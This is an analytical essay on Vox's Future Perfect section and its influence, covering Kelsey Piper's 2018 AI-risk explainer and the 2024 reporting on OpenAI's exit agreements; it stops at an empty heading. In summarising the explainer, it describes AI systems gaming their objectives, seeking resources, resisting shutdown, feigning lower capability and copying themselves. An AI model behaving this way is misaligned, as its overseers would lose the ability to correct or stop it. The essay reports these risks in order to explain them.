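# How Vox's Future Perfect influenced public and political understanding of AI risk

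## What Future Perfect is and how its influence can be judged

Future Perfect is a section of the American news site Vox that opened on 15 October 2018. Unusually, its writers pick subjects for their importance, whether or not those subjects are in the news that day. They have spent much of their time on poverty in poor countries, factory farming, pandemics and the danger that advanced AI could pose to humanity. Few general news outlets covered that danger regularly in 2018. It is much harder to establish whether Future Perfect's early coverage changed what the public or politicians think about AI than to show that it was early.

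Ezra Klein, Melissa Bell and Matthew Yglesias launched Vox in April 2014. The site is best known for explainers, articles that introduce a subject to readers with no background in it rather than report an event. That format suits AI risk, which most readers in 2018 knew only from films.

Effective altruism, the movement that shapes Future Perfect's choice of subjects, tries to use evidence and reasoning to find the ways of doing the most good. Many effective altruists give money to fight malaria, and many also count the interests of future generations. To the latter, an existential risk, meaning a danger that could cause human extinction or permanently ruin humanity's prospects, outweighs almost anything else, and many in the movement rank AI near the top of these risks. Their main technical concern is AI alignment, the problem of making AI systems pursue what their makers and users intend.

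### How the section began

Klein and Dylan Matthews, later a Vox correspondent, had been colleagues at the Washington Post, where they covered the details of Senate procedure. Kelsey Piper described an argument they used to have there in her talk *Future Perfect*, which she gave at an effective altruism conference in October 2019 after a year as one of the section's first writers. Matthews would ask whether any of their work was really important, and Klein would answer that if importance were the test, they would write only about malaria. Years later, the Rockefeller Foundation offered Vox money for journalism that stepped back from the news cycle, and they eagerly took the opportunity.

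The grant was $380,000 over 14 months, or about $27,000 a month, according to Nieman Lab's launch-day report, *Will Vox's new section on effective altruism…well, do any good?* (2018). It paid for a few new writers, an editor and a social media manager, and let Matthews leave the politics beat. Matthews and Elbert Ventura, Vox's senior policy editor, led the section. Matthews, Piper and Abby Higgins wrote for it, Byrd Pinkerton produced a weekly podcast, and Sammy Fries handled a twice-weekly newsletter.

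Future Perfect's selling points at launch were poverty and philanthropy, not AI. Matt Herrick, a Rockefeller Foundation spokesperson, told Nieman Lab that the foundation cared about lifting people out of poverty and about the large bets that wealthy donors were starting to make. From the launch-day pieces, Nieman Lab picked out an interview with Bill Gates, an analysis of routes out of extreme poverty and an article on epidemics by Barack Obama's Ebola czar. Piper's explainer on AI as a threat to humanity followed later that year.

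In her talk, Piper distinguished Future Perfect from the effective altruism movement. She said its writers assume that their readers care about the most important questions in the world, much as sports journalists assume that theirs care about sports. The writers send readers to GiveWell, which evaluates charities, but she said they would report in detail if it turned out to be fraudulently buying yachts. Vox did not want a name like "Effective Altruism Vox" because the project was journalistic, and she thought the movement did not want one either, since a newsroom would then seem to represent it. She said the section would probably refuse money from the Centre for Effective Altruism or from Open Philanthropy, a large funder close to the movement, because readers, and possibly the writers too, might then doubt that the writers were free to say what they thought.

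The separation was real but limited. Piper said that she, Matthews and Klein were all effective altruists. She found stories by reading the EA Forum, the movement's discussion site, and she asked the conference audience to email her when an article seemed likely to do more harm than good. This closeness complicates any claim about influence. An official in Washington who starts to worry about AI may have read Vox or met the same ideas through a friend, a think tank or a book from the same movement, and an outside observer would struggle to tell which.

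### Funders and owners

Rockefeller did not renew its grant. Piper told her audience that the project had been a stretch from the foundation's normal work, but that the foundation was not especially unhappy. Contributors to the EA Forum list the next major donors as James McClave in 2020, Animal Charity Evaluators in 2020 and 2021, and the BEMC Foundation from 2021 to 2023. Reason magazine reported in November 2022 that Sam Bankman-Fried, whose cryptocurrency exchange FTX had just gone bankrupt, had also made grants to media outlets including Vox.

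McClave is relevant to the AI coverage because of a reported investment in Anthropic, one of the companies that build the most capable AI models. The EA Forum's entry on Anthropic lists McClave among the investors in its first funding round, which raised $124 million, and its second, which raised $580 million. Bankman-Fried led the second round. The entry's sources for the first round include a newsletter that Piper wrote for Vox on 28 May 2021, so Future Perfect was writing about Anthropic almost from the company's start.

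Vox also has a tie to OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT and Anthropic's chief rival. In May 2024 Vox Media, then the site's parent company, signed a licensing deal with OpenAI. Piper reported on OpenAI's exit agreements with its staff the same month.

People disagree about whether any of this money biased the coverage. In its ethics guidelines, Vox (2026) says its income comes from advertising, membership and grants, denies that any of these influences what its journalists write, and promises to disclose when it covers a company with which it has a current grant or investment relationship. A licensing contract is neither a grant nor an investment, and a donor's private shares do not belong to Vox, so both seem to fall under a looser clause that has editors disclose other conflicts of interest when they judge it appropriate.

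In May 2026 Lupa Systems, the company of Rupert Murdoch's son James, agreed to buy Vox, New York Magazine and the Vox Media Podcast Network, which together made up about half of Vox Media. Neither side disclosed the price, but the New York Times reported that it was more than $300 million (cited in Fortune, 2026). Lupa Systems (2026) announced on 8 July that the purchase was complete. The three businesses now form a subsidiary that keeps the Vox Media name, and Jim Bankoff, a co-founder of the old company, remains chief executive.

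Six weeks later, Vox laid off four employees and narrowed its coverage to five areas: changes in society, shifting power, everyday economics, wellbeing and the natural world. According to a source in *Vox.com Lays Off 4 Employees After Murdoch Acquisition* (Katz, 2026), the layoffs were unrelated to the sale. Technology is not on the list, although AI coverage could probably fit under "shifting power" or "everyday economics".

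### Who has left

The section grew from three writers in 2019 to a team of nine by August 2022, but its best-known people have since left. Klein left Vox in late 2020. Piper moved to the magazine The Argument in 2025. Matthews left in December 2025 for Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy, whose funding Piper had said the section would probably decline. Izzie Ramirez, the deputy editor, quit in 2026 to found the magazine Ardently.

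That makes Sigal Samuel the person most likely to handle the AI coverage in 2026. Samuel and Piper both covered AI in the section's first year. Samuel appears as a correspondent in *Imagine a world without Trump*, an undated Vox newsletter, and takes a question from Bryan Walsh, Vox's senior editorial director, about children's future as new technology changes the world.

### How many people read it

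The most detailed public readership figures come from a talk Piper gave in 2019, when the team was publishing three to five articles a week. She estimated that about 10,000 people would read almost everything the section published. The more popular articles reached millions of people, and one on the backlash against plant-based meat reached 2.5 million in a few days. Articles on global health rarely got beyond the 10,000 regular readers, but she said AI "does pretty well".

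These figures come from one staff writer, speaking to an audience she was also inviting to help fund the section, and none of them is specific to AI. "Pretty well" could mean fifty thousand readers or a million. Many departments at Vox had page-view targets, but grants spared Piper's team most of that pressure. When the moderator asked how the section would manage without grants, she said the writers would probably drop some of the stories that performed badly and do more on AI and plant-based meat. So AI was already one of the section's more popular topics three years before ChatGPT came out.

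Future Perfect's influence may depend more on who reads it than on how many people do. Ramirez told Williams (2026), in *An ex-Vox editor is building a 'Teen Vogue for the 2030s'*, that much of the readership, and the staff's writing, leaned towards older, very well educated people and policymakers. This is an editor's impression, and she had some reason to stress it because she was explaining why she had left to write for younger women. It fits with Piper's remark that policymakers take Vox seriously. If both are right, even the 10,000 regular readers could have some influence in Washington.

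### Four grades of evidence

People discussing journalism's influence can easily go from saying "a lot of people saw it" to saying "it changed things". Sorting the evidence into four grades makes this shift easier to notice. Piper's talk provides real examples for three of the grades, while the example for the fourth is hypothetical.

1. People read it: the article on plant-based meat reached 2.5 million people.
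2. People cite it: Barack Obama recommended some of the section's articles, and senators shared others.
3. Someone acted on it: donors who gave Vox as their reason sent about $250,000 through GiveWell in 2018.
4. The action would not have happened otherwise: a reader gives to a malaria charity, and would have kept the money had the article never appeared.

The fourth grade is counterfactual influence, the difference a publication made compared with what would have happened without it. People usually mean this grade when they say that a publication mattered, but they often cite evidence from the lower grades instead.

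Evidence of one grade of influence is weak evidence of the next. Piper said senators often share articles about their own policies, but a senator can do that without learning anything from the article. The GiveWell figure is better evidence because it comes from donors explaining why they gave. Piper thought it was an undercount, since some donors give directly to the charities and others leave the box asking for their reasons blank. But the figure covers all of 2018, and Future Perfect launched in mid-October. Piper pointed out that most donations arrive in November and December, but conceded that Future Perfect could not take all the credit. Matthews had been writing about effective altruism for Vox well before the launch. A donor who sincerely named Vox might also have given anyway.

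We can't observe what would have happened since 2018 without Future Perfect, so evidence of the fourth grade is always indirect. It is fairly strong when only one publication had the facts and the people who acted did so within days, naming the article as their reason, but weak when many outlets were running much the same story. The section's influence also depends on whether Vox would have run the articles without it. Looking back after the first year, Matthews thought this was possible for some of them, but unlikely.

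An article can pass all four tests and still do harm. Piper had heard the worry that AI coverage would persuade a great many people of a simple story when they turned out to need a more complicated one, and use up public goodwill along the way. In the simple story, technology companies are about to do something stupid and governments should regulate them before they do. In the more complicated one, anybody who builds advanced AI, including governments and nonprofits, will run into very hard technical problems, which could end badly even under rules that look conservative. The stories differ in framing, which is what each presents as the problem, its cause and its remedy. Piper hoped that Future Perfect was doing more good than harm, and said she wanted to hear from anyone who disagreed.

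## The 2018 explainer on AI as a threat to humanity

Kelsey Piper published *The case for taking AI seriously as a threat to humanity* on 21 December 2018, about two months after Future Perfect opened. She normally published around four articles a week, but she had several weeks to write this one and spent several more revising it. She described the process in *Kelsey Piper on whether journalists have room to write about important things* (Wiblin and Harris, 2019), an interview on the podcast of 80,000 Hours, which gives career advice to effective altruists. Her editor first wrote down about ten questions that a smart person might ask after hearing only that effective altruists worry about AI, including why nobody could just turn it off. In the finished article, Piper answers nine questions in more than 5,000 words.

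### The nine questions

The article opens with Stephen Hawking's warning that full AI could end the human race and Elon Musk's description of it as humanity's biggest existential threat. Piper expects readers to balk at this, so she moves straight on to prominent figures at Oxford and Berkeley and to researchers working in the field. She told Rob Wiblin, the podcast's host, that she did this deliberately because she often heard people dismiss AI risk as Silicon Valley deciding that Silicon Valley would save or destroy the world. She wanted to show that much of the worry came from universities and went back to the early days of computing.

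Piper begins by distinguishing narrow AI, which beats people at one well-defined task such as chess, from general AI, which would surpass them in many fields. She then cites Rosie Campbell of the Center for Human-Compatible AI (CHAI), the Berkeley research centre led by the computer scientist Stuart Russell. Campbell argued that today's problems with AI are small versions of the larger risk, because both come from the gap between what people tell a system to do and what they want. A system told to get a high score in a video game, for example, will hack the scoring instead of playing well if it finds a way. Piper treats biased software for predicting which convicts will reoffend as another example of this problem. She told Wiblin that she came to this view while writing, and that she had previously heard people treat bias as a distraction from AI risk.

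Piper says a computer could one day be as smart as a person, though none is yet. For most of AI's history, researchers lacked computing power, and many old methods started to work once researchers had more of it. She also explains recursive self-improvement, in which an AI that is good only at engineering builds a better AI, which then builds an even better one. The mathematician I.J. Good described this process in 1965.

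The third question is how AI could wipe us out. In Piper's scenario, people ask an AI to estimate a number with high confidence, and it releases a biological weapon so that it can use all the world's computers for the calculation. Her real examples, from a list by Victoria Krakovna, a researcher at Google's AI lab DeepMind, are systems that followed their instructions without doing what people wanted. In one example, researchers tried to teach simulated creatures to jump by measuring how high their feet got, and the creatures grew into tall poles and did flips. To explain how such failures could lead to extinction, Piper uses a 2009 paper by the computer scientist Steve Omohundro, who argued that a system with almost any goal will try to gather resources and avoid being switched off, since both help it reach the goal.

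This is the weakest step in the article. Krakovna's examples show that AI systems exploit badly specified goals, but a creature that grows into a pole is not protecting itself or collecting resources. Piper wrote that systems already do such things, as weird glitches in games, but this overstates what the glitches she describes show. In 2018 the claim about self-preservation rested mostly on Omohundro's theoretical argument.

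Her fourth answer covers the history of the worry and the disagreement about it. Alan Turing expected machines to take control eventually. The Oxford philosopher Nick Bostrom made the modern case in *Superintelligence* (2014), and Eliezer Yudkowsky, who founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, spent much of his career trying to persuade other researchers. But the computer scientist Oren Etzioni wrote an op-ed denying that experts saw superintelligent AI as a threat, and Russell and a colleague wrote a reply. Piper suggests that the two camps disagree less than they seem to. Her example is Yann LeCun, then Facebook's chief AI scientist, who thought an AI uprising very unlikely but still wanted people to design precautions.

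LeCun fits that description, but not every sceptic does. Piper told Wiblin that many experts think general AI is so distant, and its design so unknown, that safety work now would make no progress. These experts disagree with the article's practical conclusion, even if they accept that the danger could become real one day. To her credit, Piper also wrote that there was nothing like an expert consensus.

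The fifth question is whether people could just turn the AI off. Piper answers that a smart system would foresee the attempt, avoid alarming anyone, and perhaps pretend to be less capable than it was. If it had internet access, it could also copy itself elsewhere. She adds that because many companies and governments are building AI, everyone depends on the least careful of them. The sixth question is what people were doing about these risks, and she reports an estimate that only about 50 people in the world worked full time on technical AI safety. The last three questions are whether AI is more likely to kill us than climate change, whether it could turn out benevolent, and how worried to be. She ends by asking for preparation, whether or not fear is warranted.

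### What changed after 2018

In the original opening, which a blog called TheWAY copied six days after publication, Piper wrote that careless use of advanced AI "could end all life on earth". Vox later changed this to "could permanently cut off human civilization from a good future". The new wording is harder to picture, but it is closer to the meaning of existential risk and no longer implies that AI would have to end all life to count as a catastrophe.

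AI systems have since overcome several of the limits that Piper described. She wrote that nobody knew how to design a system that could read a book and retain an understanding of its concepts, which language models now do routinely. Self-driving cars, which she called mediocre even in the best conditions, now carry paying passengers. Recursive self-improvement, once a thought experiment, is becoming a practical concern. Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026) lists the ability to speed up AI research among the past year's leaps, along with autonomy and cyber capability. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said in Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026) that models were "getting superhuman in many of their capabilities".

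Most of these errors made AI look weaker than it soon became, so they don't undermine her argument. But her examples mostly come from systems that learned to maximise a score in a game, whereas the leading models of 2026 first learn from enormous amounts of text. A reader today could fairly ask for newer evidence that the same problem occurs in these models.

### What was new about it

Almost none of the ideas were new, even to general readers. In 2013 the magazine Aeon published a long essay by Ross Andersen about Bostrom's institute at Oxford and the ways humanity might end. The next year Hawking, Russell, the physicist Max Tegmark and a fourth scientist warned in the Independent that people were not taking advanced AI seriously enough. In 2015 Tim Urban explained superintelligence at great length, with stick-figure drawings, on the blog Wait But Why. *Superintelligence FAQ*, a guide loosely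 adapted from Bostrom's book, also cites Musk, Russell and Bostrom much as Piper does.

Each of these reached people outside the field, and Urban's posts probably did more than most to popularize the subject. But Aeon's readers had sought out a magazine of ideas, and Urban's liked very long blog posts. The Independent is a general newspaper, but its piece was an opinion article by famous scientists. Piper was a staff reporter at a general news site, and she wrote for smart readers who knew nothing about the topic, as Vox had trained her to. She could also keep returning to the subject. Seven weeks before the explainer, she had argued in *Why Elon Musk fears artificial intelligence* (2018) that the risk wasn't just a weird worry of Musk's.

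By February 2019 she had followed the explainer with an article written partly with an AI's help and another on a study that found people in Silicon Valley less worried about AI than the general public. In a list of forecasts for 2019, written with her colleague Dylan Matthews, she gave even odds that DeepMind would make impressive progress on a new kind of problem. She thought the company did so within weeks, with a program that played the strategy game StarCraft. She was less sure how to cover finer disputes, such as how OpenAI's approach to safety differed from that of Yudkowsky's institute, and told Wiblin she was still looking for news hooks.

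The explainer's basic framing was still in use four years later. The headline of *AI experts are increasingly afraid of what they're creating* (2022) relies on the people who build AI, as the explainer had done after its first two sentences, and the line beneath it ties the danger to AI becoming more capable. Experts had replaced Musk in the headline. Such a headline can't explain why they are afraid, which took Piper several thousand words to do in 2018.

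### Doubts about publicity

In a 2019 talk, Piper worried that coverage would spread the simple story about careless companies instead of the harder one about unsolved technical problems. In the explainer, she mostly tells the harder story. Her examples have no villain, and she writes that nobody yet knows how to take the right precautions and that everyone would also have to be willing to take them. But someone who remembers only the passage about the least careful developer has the simple story. Piper told Wiblin that many of the reactions she got were to headlines, so most readers may not have absorbed the difference.

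Wiblin raised a related doubt, common among effective altruists, that short articles strip complicated ideas of the detail people need to act on them. Piper largely agreed, saying that very few complicated ideas stick after one 2,000-word article and that the best hope was to interest people enough to read more. When he asked about publishing half as many articles at twice the length, she said Vox believed it had to publish often to keep readers engaged. Her AI explainer was unusually long, and she thought that making it longer would have added nothing.

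He also asked whether raising the alarm could start an arms race by convincing companies or governments that AI was too important to fall behind in. Piper said she tried to make AI sound "as un-sexy as possible". She avoided promising an end to death or the colonisation of the galaxy, and stressed that an AI nobody could control would benefit no one, including its makers. This is sensible but can't remove the problem, because readers have to believe that AI could become extremely powerful before the danger makes sense. Wiblin thought Vox was only a tiny part of that discussion.

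His hardest question was how a better-informed public would lower the risk at all. Piper answered that someone considering work on AI safety would find it easier if friends and family had heard of the problem and thought it worthwhile, instead of taking it for a "weird Silicon Valley, apocalypse cult thing". She didn't know how much there was to gain beyond that. This kind of influence is plausible, but it would leave almost no record.

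### Evidence of its effect

The best-documented change of mind was that of Matthews, Piper's colleague at Vox, who had been publicly sceptical about AI risk. Wiblin recalled him tweeting that he had changed his mind, and Piper said the article was part of the reason. She said the argument that scaling up current techniques would also scale up their visible failures was new and compelling to him. She added that he had already been moving that way and that their views had never differed as much as it seemed. Because they worked together, his case is weak evidence of how the article affected readers who didn't know her.

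The day the article came out, Russell's centre posted a short notice headed "CHAI Influences Vox Article", because Piper had quoted Russell and Campbell (CHAI, 2018). The notice is evidence that experts in the field helped shape what Vox told its readers, but it does not show that Vox changed anything at Berkeley.

The clearest reuse of the explainer is in effective altruism's own introductory reading. The EA Handbook (2020) links to it in the chapter on risks from AI, as the first article after the chapter's introduction. People were still reading it in July 2025, almost seven years after its publication, when two readers complained that they couldn't finish it because Vox now required a subscription, and another supplied an archived copy. The article became teaching material, but for people who had already chosen to study effective altruism. Documented uses in other courses are hard to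 find, and it is unclear whether parliamentary papers or policy reports drew on it.

Surveys of effective altruists appear to count against the explainer's influence. In Sleegers and Moss's *EA Survey 2022*, 13.1% of respondents had first heard of effective altruism through a book, article or blog post. The article they mentioned most was *Famine, Affluence, and Morality*, an essay by the philosopher Peter Singer, followed by pieces from outlets including the New York Times, the BBC, the Guardian and the Atlantic. Vox is not among the outlets listed, nor does it appear among the leading articles in the 2024 survey.

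Vox's absence from the survey's list is weak evidence about its influence on views of AI risk, because the question was about effective altruism. A reader could finish the explainer worried about AI but never join the movement or see the survey. The counts were also small enough that several people could have named Vox without it making the list, since Singer's essay came top in 2022 with 13 mentions. Piper's personal blog, The Unit of Caring, was among the three most-mentioned blogs that year, so her writing did bring some people into the movement.

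No one seems to have tested the explainer on ordinary readers. The closest study is a pilot of shorter texts that Noah Wilson reports in *Effective AI Outreach*. He randomly assigned 100 people in the United States to read one of four texts about AI risk, 25 to each, and then asked whether it had changed their concern about catastrophe and their support for federal regulation. They took an average of three minutes to read the text and answer the questions. Afterwards, 79 said they were more concerned, including 21 who chose "much more concerned", and 80 said they were more supportive of regulation.

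Those figures almost certainly overstate the effect. Wilson did not measure anyone's views beforehand, had no comparison group that read something else, and did not check whether the change lasted. Twenty of the participants were his friends and family. The answer sheet offered three degrees of "more concerned" but only one of "less concerned", and it was obvious which answer the texts were meant to produce. The study still suggests that a short text can make many people say they are more worried right after reading it.

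In one of Wilson's comparisons, the text closest to Piper's central argument, about AI taking its goals literally and seeking resources to reach them, scored lowest on concern, at 1.24 on a scale from −1 to 3. A story about people gradually losing control of AI scored highest, at 1.88. With so few readers, differences of that size could easily be chance (p = 0.18), but they are a reason to test whether the most careful explanation is also the most persuasive.

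Specialists may need a different kind of text. When Vael Gates and Collin Burns showed introductory safety readings to 28 machine-learning researchers, the researchers preferred technical pieces written for people like them. Public worry also doesn't necessarily lead to action. In *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) argue that messages centred on extinction have not produced sustained mobilisation, partly because people avoid thinking about death and can't easily connect the danger to their own lives. Piper's explainer has the same difficulty, although she was hoping for understanding and a little respect for the people working on the problem rather than a mass movement.

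## The 2024 reporting on OpenAI's exit agreements and its use in Congress

The influence of Future Perfect's May 2024 reporting on OpenAI is much easier to trace than that of the 2018 explainer. OpenAI changed its contracts within a week, and the members of Congress who wrote to the company that summer cited their sources in footnotes.

The episode began on 14 May 2024, when Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's co-founder and chief scientist, and Jan Leike announced that they were leaving. Together they had led the superalignment team, which worked on aligning very capable AI. Sutskever posted a friendly farewell, while Leike wrote only "I resigned", and people spent the next few days guessing what had happened.

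On 17 May 2024, Future Perfect ran two articles. Vox's parent company signed its licensing deal with OpenAI the same month. In *Why the OpenAI Team In Charge of Safeguarding Humanity Imploded*, Samuel counted at least five other safety-minded employees who had quit or been pushed out since November 2023, when the board briefly fired Sam Altman. Her sources told her that safety-minded employees had lost faith in Altman. She thought this was a more likely explanation for the departures than the popular theory that Sutskever had seen a terrifying breakthrough. She also mentioned that people who left without signing a non-disparagement agreement, a contract not to criticise the company, gave up their equity.

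Piper had seen the agreement and reported in *ChatGPT can talk, but OpenAI employees sure can’t* (2024) that it barred former employees from criticising OpenAI for the rest of their lives, and even from admitting that the agreement existed. Anyone who refused to sign it, or signed and then broke it, could lose all their vested equity, the stake in the company that they had already earned.

### How the agreement worked

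OpenAI employees often get most of their pay as equity, and they tend to think of the vested part as already theirs. But because OpenAI is private, they can't sell their equity on the stock market and have to wait for a tender offer, an occasional sale that the company organises.

New employees signed papers saying that anyone who left had to sign a "general release" within 60 days or lose their equity. A general release is normally just a promise not to sue, so even a careful reader had little reason to worry about it. The document employees received when they resigned also contained the lifelong ban on criticism and the secrecy clause. In two cases that Piper reviewed, departing employees had seven days to sign it. When one of them asked for another week, a company representative refused.

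One former employee hired a lawyer and refused to sign. OpenAI then stopped threatening to cancel his equity and instead said that he could not take part in future tender offers. He would have kept shares he had no way to sell, and OpenAI could still have said truthfully that it had never taken back anyone's vested equity. Chambord Benton-Hayes, a California employment lawyer, told Piper that threatening to take back vested equity was "egregious and unusual".

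For the public, the secrecy clause was arguably worse than the ban on criticism. Outsiders see little of what happens inside an AI company, so they watch what its safety researchers say, if anything, when they leave. If departing researchers are free to criticise, their silence is mild evidence that they saw nothing very alarming. Under OpenAI's agreement, their silence was hardly evidence of anything, but outsiders didn't know to discount it because nobody who had signed could mention the agreement. Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, told staff that the equity provision dated from 2019, so this may have gone on for five years.

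The story came out because one researcher, Daniel Kokotajlo, had refused to sign OpenAI's exit agreement. He quit by 18 April 2024 after losing confidence that the company would behave responsibly, and gave up his equity. *OpenAI*, a long post on the departures by the blogger Zvi, put the equity's value at 85% of his family's net worth. Kokotajlo had publicly confirmed that he gave it up and shared details with Piper. Because he hadn't signed, he was free to criticise OpenAI, but a separate duty of confidentiality still barred him from revealing its secrets.

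### From the first article to the reversal

OpenAI did not comment in time for Piper's first article. Afterwards a spokesperson told her that the company had never cancelled anyone's vested equity and would not do so if people refused to sign. Piper asked whether this was a change of policy, as her sources thought, and the spokesperson answered, "This statement reflects reality."

Altman apologised on X the next day. He acknowledged that the exit papers had contained a provision about cancelling equity but said that OpenAI had never used it. He wrote, "i did not know this was happening and i should have", and invited worried former employees to contact him.

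By 22 May, former employees had given Piper hundreds of pages of documents, and she published a follow-up. Kwon had signed a letter telling departing employees to sign a release within 60 days if they wanted to keep their vested equity. Brad Lightcap, the chief operating officer, had signed the non-disparagement agreement. On 10 April 2023, Altman had signed the incorporation papers of the company that holds employees' equity. Those papers gave OpenAI the power to cancel the equity of anyone who didn't sign a release, reduce a dismissed employee's stake to zero, and decide who could sell in a tender offer.

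Gizmodo took the documents to suggest that Altman had known about the clauses. The documents are hard to reconcile with his apology, but people do sign long legal documents without reading every clause. Piper asked OpenAI how the clauses could have been included without Altman's knowledge, and the company did not answer directly. The evidence against Kwon and Lightcap is stronger, because they signed the papers that departing employees received, which stated the condition explicitly.

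On the same Wednesday, Altman, Kwon and Lightcap answered questions about the agreements at a weekly staff meeting, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Leaders Address Staff Concerns Over Equity, Johansson* (2024). On Thursday 23 May, OpenAI wrote to former employees that it had not cancelled any vested equity and would not, whether or not they had signed the agreements. It also removed the non-disparagement clause from its standard exit papers and released former staff from it. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Releases Former Staffers From Non-Disparagement Clauses* (2024) reported that the release excluded people whose agreements were mutual, meaning OpenAI had also promised not to disparage them.

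The company was vaguer about tender offers. It told Piper that former employees had always been able to sell at the same price regardless of where they worked, and that it didn't expect this to change. That did not help anyone worried about being shut out for refusing to sign or for criticising the company.

### Whether OpenAI would have changed anyway

Bloomberg reported that employees had been raising concerns since Vox's article, and that some disliked tying non-disparagement to their shares. OpenAI faced other controversies that week. Leike had just said that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products", and the actress Scarlett Johansson was accusing the company of imitating her voice. Neither concerned the exit agreements. Most of the pressure to change the agreements probably came from OpenAI's own staff, who had a great deal of money at stake, and Vox contributed by telling them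 what they would have to sign when they left.

Kwon told staff that his team had caught the provision about a month earlier, so OpenAI may already have been fixing it. But the company was still issuing papers with the old terms on 29 April, and correcting the template would not have released people who had already signed.

Kokotajlo's case is a better reason to doubt that Vox was indispensable. He had already said publicly that he gave up his equity, and plenty of reporters would have wanted the story. The New York Times was quoting him by 4 June. Without Piper, another outlet would probably have reported the agreement within weeks. It is less clear that anyone else would have got the documents, since former employees took a risk in handing them over. They may have trusted Piper because she had interviewed OpenAI's founders as early as 2019 and was well known among effective altruists, but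 that is a guess.

### The open letter and the SEC complaint

On 4 June, a group of current and former OpenAI employees published an open letter, *A Right to Warn about Artificial Intelligence*. They wanted AI companies to exempt staff from non-disclosure agreements to let them warn regulators and the public about risks. Platformer's *What aren’t the OpenAI whistleblowers saying?* quotes the New York Times report on the group, which covered the exit agreements but more broadly accused OpenAI of putting profits and growth first. Kokotajlo told the Times that the company was "recklessly racing" to build AI that can do anything a person can.

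The group was asking for more than OpenAI had conceded in May. Former staff could now criticize the company, but they still couldn't disclose much of what they knew.

Also in June, whistleblowers complained to the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC). The Washington Post (2024) first reported the complaint on 13 July, based on their seven-page letter to the SEC's chairman. The whistleblowers alleged that OpenAI required staff to get its consent before giving information to federal authorities, and to waive the payments federal law offers whistleblowers. They also said that its non-disparagement clauses had no exception for reporting securities violations. They wanted the SEC to fine OpenAI for each improper agreement.

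OpenAI spokesperson Hannah Wong replied that the company's whistleblower policy protected employees' rights and that it had already removed the non-disparagement terms. The Post could not establish whether the SEC had opened an investigation.

Piper had shown that the agreements were harsh and secret. The whistleblowers argued that the agreements were illegal and kept information from the government as well as the public. That gave Congress a more obvious reason to get involved.

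### Three letters from Congress

On 22 July, Senators Brian Schatz, Ben Ray Luján, Peter Welch, Mark Warner and Angus King sent Altman a letter with twelve questions about safety, security and employment (Office of Senator Schatz, 2024). The senators linked five articles as the "recent reports" that prompted the letter, two from the New York Times, two from the Washington Post, and Samuel's.

They link Piper's follow-up separately, where they ask Altman to confirm that OpenAI will not enforce permanent non-disparagement agreements. They then ask whether OpenAI will drop any other terms that could punish employees for speaking up, such as barring them from tender offers. They cite no source for the second question, but Piper's follow-up had described the threat to bar employees from tender offers and called on OpenAI to give it up.

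The letter's other questions draw little on Vox's reporting. The senators cite OpenAI and Fortune on the company's promise to spend 20% of its computing power on safety research, the New York Times on a hack, and the Washington Post on safety testing. Whistleblower Network News, covering the letter, credited Vox with being the first to obtain and publish the agreements.

Kwon replied on 31 July. NDTV (2024) reported that OpenAI promised not to enforce non-disparagement agreements, except mutual ones. OpenAI had already said this on 23 May, so on that point the senators got written confirmation but no new concession.

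Kwon also reaffirmed the 20% computing pledge, which OpenAI had made to its superalignment team in 2023. That team no longer existed, and Altman then described the pledge on X as covering "safety efforts across the entire company". In April 2026 the newsletter Tech Brew relayed a New Yorker report that the team had received only around 1% to 2%.

Senator Charles Grassley, an Iowa Republican, wrote on 1 August. He relied on the whistleblowers' letter to the SEC, the two Washington Post articles and the employees' open letter, and did not cite Vox (Grassley, 2024). He asked whether OpenAI had removed the restrictive terms, how often employees had requested permission to disclose information to federal authorities, and how many SEC investigations the company had faced.

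The Post got the whistleblowers' letter from Grassley's office, which said that whistleblowers had supplied it, according to ABC News' *OpenAI whistleblowers ask SEC to investigate the company's non-disclosure agreements with employees*, although the footnotes make it look as if Grassley learned of the problem from the Post. Grassley had also been objecting to restrictive non-disclosure agreements for over a decade. Vox may have had an indirect effect by encouraging the whistleblowers, but Grassley's interest doesn't seem to have depended on any news outlet.

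Senator Elizabeth Warren and Representative Lori Trahan made the most direct use of Piper's work. In their letter of 8 August (Office of Senator Warren, 2024), they quote her statement that the clauses barred employees "for the rest of their lives, from criticizing their former employer". They also cite the same article for the threat to vested equity, but slightly overstate it by writing that people "would lose" their equity, where Piper wrote that they "can lose" it.

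For most of their other claims, they cite different outlets: CNBC on OpenAI's reversal, the New York Times on its putting profits ahead of safety, the Washington Post on rushed testing and the Wall Street Journal on Altman's investments. When they argue that the former employees' revelations show the need for whistleblower protections in AI, they cite the New York Times.

Warren and Trahan wanted to know whether Congress needed to step in. They asked for copies of OpenAI's employee handbook and the messages releasing staff from the agreements. They also asked how many reports had come through an anonymous hotline that Kwon had mentioned to the five senators, and how OpenAI handled safety reviews and Altman's conflicts of interest. OpenAI had introduced the hotline in March 2024, two months before the Vox articles, so the articles did not prompt it.

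They also quote the whistleblowers telling the SEC that OpenAI may be making reforms "in light of public disclosures of their illegal contracts". The line doesn't mention Vox, but Piper had published the contracts, so her work was probably among those disclosures.

The timing suggests the SEC complaint did more than Vox to get Congress involved. The five senators wrote more than two months after Piper's first article, but only nine days after the Post reported the complaint. Grassley's staff had contacted OpenAI three days before that. The letters would probably have gone out without Vox, though with less detail about what OpenAI had made people sign.

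### Speaking out in 2026

In early October 2026, OpenAI fired three employees, Mikita Balesni, Tomek Korbak and Jasmine Wang. The three said OpenAI had punished them for being outspoken about safety or for working with outside researchers, according to NPR's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026). OpenAI denied this and said the employees had mishandled sensitive information.

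Whoever is right, the three publicly criticised OpenAI within about a week of leaving, which the old agreement would have forbidden if they had signed it. This is consistent with the 2024 reversal having lasted, but it is weak evidence without knowing what they signed, since Kokotajlo was able to speak out even under the old rules by giving up his equity.

Access to information has changed less. *OpenAI's safety firings raise awkward questions* (Nolan, 2026) took the firings to show that AI companies alone still decide what the public learns about their safety incidents. A former employee who calls OpenAI careless may no longer have to fear losing their shares, but they could have to disclose confidential information to prove it. The employees behind the June 2024 letter also wanted protection for such disclosures, which OpenAI's May 2024 concessions did not provide.

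## Other outlets and the surges of public concern in 2023 and 2026

For a few days in May 2024, Future Perfect was almost the only outlet covering OpenAI's exit agreements. Others have always shared its broader warnings about AI, and by 2023 many large news organisations were running stories about AI wiping out humanity. This makes it much harder to tell what Future Perfect's broader warnings added.

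### How other outlets covered the danger

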